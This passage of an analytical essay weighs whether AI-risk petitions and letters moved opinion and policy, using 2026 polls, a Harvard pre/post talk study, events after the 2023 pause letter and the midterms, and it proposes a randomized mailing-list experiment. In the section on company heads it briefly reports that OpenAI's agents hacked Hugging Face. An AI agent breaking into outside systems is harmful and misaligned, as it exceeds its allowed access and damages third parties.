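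The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further in the launch announcement that Hardin wrote, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." The poll found that 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible, and he seems to have counted everyone else as opposed to a race. But the pollster classed 16% of adults as "bought in" to developing superhuman AI under current conditions. That group includes the 5%, so about 11% of adults must have been content for companies to build it through normal business processes. Another 16% gave ambiguous answers.

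Respondents also supported several approaches at once. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and an immediate pause had 64%. Regulation "like pharmaceuticals" and regulation "like software" were both among the three most popular options, although drugs need approval before sale and most software doesn't. Respondents could support every option, so they didn't have to decide what they would give up.

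AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%, but they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. In addition, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. A campaigner could cite any of these three results as public support for a ban. The AI Policy Institute paired most options with the strongest objection to them, which makes its forced choices a harder test than simply asking people whether they agree.

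In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, with support from 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans. The firm published the results a day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, so most respondents probably answered before they could have heard of him.

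The 68% and 21% figures can both be right because the first estimates how voters would react if the bill were the only proposal in the news, and the second estimates how many would still want a ban if Congress offered them safety standards instead. Opponents of a ban in Congress could propose such standards, so campaigners who rely on the higher figure may see their majority shrink once a milder bill appears.

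### Before and after a talk at Harvard

A poll taken at a single time can't separate a campaign's effect from opinions people already held. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tried to measure a change directly. About 180 people attended the event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, followed by 13 minutes for the audience. Attendees answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event, and 89 completed both surveys.

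One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose by one 20-point band, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same band, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

Agreement with the extinction sentence rose from 93% to 96%, a net gain of two people. Strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%, or 11 people. Almost everyone in the audience already agreed, so there were few people left to persuade, and people who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are not representative of the general public. AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question in 2023 that left out the assumption about unimpeded companies.

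Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. If this pattern holds elsewhere, campaigners would change more minds by speaking to newcomers than to people who already follow the debate. But the groups are very small, and the experts may already have heard all the arguments.

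Soares helped write the study of his own talk, and there was no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates to please a speaker who was still in the room, although the polling was anonymous. Forty others answered only the first survey, and if unpersuaded people were more likely to skip the second, the real change was smaller than the measured one. The study recorded beliefs but not actions, and it had no later follow-up, so the change might have faded within a week. An organiser with more applicants than seats could improve on this by allocating tickets by lottery, then asking winners and losers six months later whether they had contacted a legislator.

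### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

A campaign could also change opinion for the worse. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report that many AI ethics researchers complain that warnings about extinction draw regulators, academics and funders away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about jobs and policing. Critics made this complaint about the pause letter within days of its release.

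Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe reduce concern about AI's immediate harms. Their three online experiments, published in 2025, had 10,800 participants in total from the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or described its benefits. Participants then rated how concerned they were about various dangers. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry.

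This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry to share out. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, and the samples were large enough to detect small shifts. But survey respondents can rate every danger highly, and the critics' complaint is mainly about foundations' fixed budgets and parliamentary committees' limited time. To test it, researchers would have to follow grants and hearings over several years. Bristow and colleagues also point out that the two camps support many of the same policies, so some of the attention that extinction warnings attract may help both.

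### What followed the pause letter

The pause letter's main demand failed. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, a successor to its strongest models. Sam Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he was correcting a draft of the letter, not announcing a concession. If OpenAI trained nothing larger than GPT-4 for six months, as the signers wanted, it may have done so for its own reasons, so conduct alone is a poor measure of the letter's effect.

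Governments were much more active. A US Senate subcommittee questioned Altman on 16 May, and seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including China, signed a declaration on the risks. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes that week, which partly met the letter's request for new public bodies.

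Some documents connect the letter to these events. In April 2023, some members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law published their own open letter. They disagreed with some of the pause letter's more alarming claims but accepted its core message, and asked for a world summit on AI. Gary Marcus, one of the three witnesses at the Senate hearing, had signed the pause letter. Lawmakers went on citing the letter for years. A later bill in Congress to halt the building of AI data centres begins with warnings from Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies, and cites both the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. These citations show that the drafters knew the texts and thought they would persuade colleagues, but the drafters might have written the bill without them.

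The main rival explanation is the technology itself. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 eight days before the date on the letter. Politicians who tried either had a reason to hold hearings even if they had never read a petition, and GPT-4 and the letter came too close together for timing to separate their effects. Some of the work was also older. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021, and Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023.

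There is a somewhat better case for crediting the summit to the extinction statement, but not to the statement alone. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, publicly responded to the statement within days of its release on 30 May and announced the summit on 7 June. But he had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. He might have announced the same summit without the statement, perhaps with less emphasis on extreme risks.

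The two texts probably made it easier for officials to discuss extinction without embarrassment, but they probably didn't create the interest in AI that spring. Researchers could test the first claim by searching parliamentary records for the texts' distinctive comparisons and phrases, which a speaker who had only tried ChatGPT would have been unlikely to come up with.

### The company heads' calls for a slower pace

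In September 2026 several company heads asked for something closer to what the signers had wanted in 2023. Lexie White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Dario Amodei's essay. Amodei named two developments that had convinced him, neither of them a petition: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, and the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

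Amodei's own account isn't conclusive, because a chief executive has reason to present a decision as a response to facts rather than pressure. The order of events doesn't settle the question either, since each could have contributed to what followed. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, the employees published their letter on 28 July, Coxon resigned on 8 September and Amodei published his essay on 12 September. Amodei had signed the employees' letter, so it can't be counted simply as outside pressure on him.

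All four men had signed either the pause letter or the extinction statement in 2023. The consistency effect might explain their positions in 2026, since they would have looked hypocritical if they had dismissed a danger they had publicly warned about. Or they may have held the same opinion throughout and expressed it whenever it suited them. Comparing them with company heads who never signed would help, but there are too few for a statistical analysis. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent evaluators while stressing the need to spread AI's benefits faster.

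Calls for a slower pace are only statements, and the companies' conduct was mixed. Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. But White also reports that Anthropic had decided not to submit its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the UK AI Security Institute for testing. Researchers could check whether the calls changed anything by recording when each company starts and finishes its largest training runs and comparing the intervals with those before September, but the companies would have to disclose the dates.

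### The 2026 elections

AI became an issue in the midterm elections that November. Campaigners could reasonably hope that they had helped, although voters' priorities offer little evidence of it. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That leaves at most about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. The survey covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, PBS News reported the same evening, so sampling error can't explain much of this result.

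Other polls had similar results. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were the leading concerns in Gallup's survey (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned with economic issues (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). In an AP-NORC survey, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

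When AI came up in the campaign, the dispute was often about land and electricity. The same EconoTimes article mentions a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Candidates of both parties responded. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres, and that Amy Acton, the Democrat running for governor of Ohio, wanted a "conditional" one.

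People can oppose a data centre without fearing superintelligence. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* observes that local campaigns tend to focus on water, that some opponents of AI dismiss extinction warnings as industry hype, and that activists who stop a nearby data centre may lose interest in the larger questions. Whittaker (2026), in *Proceed with Caution*, describes a July survey in which 1,000 registered voters worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families.

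Fear for jobs is another possible cause of shifts in opinion that might be credited to a campaign. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 7 in 10 Americans in March 2026 thought AI would cut jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults that February and March and found that 41% of those with a job worried about losing it, or some of their hours, to AI. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites surveys by Data for Progress in which the share of voters who expected AI to hurt the economy rose nine points to 46% between December 2025 and February 2026. None of the six main AI risk campaigns began in those months. Opinion on AI can evidently move quickly without a new petition, so petitions shouldn't be credited with every shift.

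Each possible cause would have produced a different pattern. If campaigns about superintelligence made AI an election issue, candidates should have talked about losing control of AI, and attention should have risen after each launch. If data centres were the cause, attention should have been greatest near proposed sites. If insiders' warnings and accidents were the cause, talk of extinction should have jumped in late July and September. The candidates' moratoriums best fit the data centre explanation, and the emergency appeals in Congress best fit the one about warnings and accidents.

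The bill to ban superintelligence is harder to attribute. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, is dated 3 September, five days before Coxon's posts. The two sponsors unveiled the bill itself on the 23rd. They had asked for much the same thing as the signers of the 2025 statement, but in the announcement they cited the "frightening" stories about AI companies that were appearing nearly every day.

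### An experiment on a mailing list

An organiser could settle the argument about slacktivism, at least for one campaign, by randomly dividing a mailing list in two and inviting only one half to sign a petition about AI. The other half would get an email with the same news at the same length, but no petition, so that any difference came from the invitation to sign and not from the reminder about AI. Over the next six months, staff would send everyone identical requests to phone a legislator, give money and come to a meeting, then compare how the two halves responded.

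Staff would then compare everyone in the two halves, including people who never opened the email or declined to sign. Comparing signers with everyone else would repeat the weakness of most earlier research. Staff could identify who had acted from personal links to a calling tool, payment records and sign-in sheets. These records would not include anyone who phoned a legislator independently, so staff should also survey a random sample of a few thousand people from each half.

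The sample has to be large because few people take the harder steps. Let *q*₀ be the share of the uninvited half who act and *q*₁ the share of the invited half. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each half needs about

(1.96 + 0.842)² × (*q*₀(1 − *q*₀) + *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)) ÷ (*q*₁ − *q*₀)²

people. For a rise from 2.0% to 2.3%, that is about 36,700 in each half, or 73,400 altogether. Ekō and the Future of Life Institute have each reported more signatures than that, though they may not be free to email everyone. If the two halves came out equal, the result would still be informative, because the margin of error would be only about 0.2 percentage points in either direction. It would rule out both a large recruiting effect and a large displacement effect across the list.

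Many people will ignore the invitation, so signing must raise a signer's chance of acting by much more than 0.3 points for the effect to be detectable. If 30% of the invited half sign, and the invitation doesn't affect the others, a signer's chance must rise from 2% to 3%. If only 4% sign, as in the Twitter experiments, it must rise from 2% to 9.5%. If 10% sign and their chance of acting rises from 2% to 3%, each half would need about 315,000 people for the effect to be detectable.

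Staff could reduce these numbers by assigning people to groups after they click a link. Everyone would get an email linking to an article about AI, and the website would show a petition under the article to a random half of visitors. People who click are more interested, so perhaps half of those shown the petition would sign. If the other figures stayed the same, about 13,800 visitors in each group would be enough to detect the rise from 2% to 3% among signers. The result would apply only to people who click on such links, but those are the people an organiser most hopes to recruit.

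Signers may also forward the petition to friends in the uninvited half, which would make the two halves more alike and hide part of the effect. Staff can limit this by assigning whole households or towns together, though the experiment would then need more people. The experiment wouldn't hurt the campaign much, because staff can invite the uninvited half once the six months are over. If 4% of people accept an invitation, leaving out 36,700 people delays fewer than 1,500 signatures.

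A similar trial could measure the effect on legislators. Team Human could send its signers' names first to a randomly chosen half of the 435 House members, then count how many in each half mention superintelligence in public over the following month. With about 217 members in each half, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a doubling in the share who mention it, from 10% to 20%, but would probably miss a rise from 10% to 12%.
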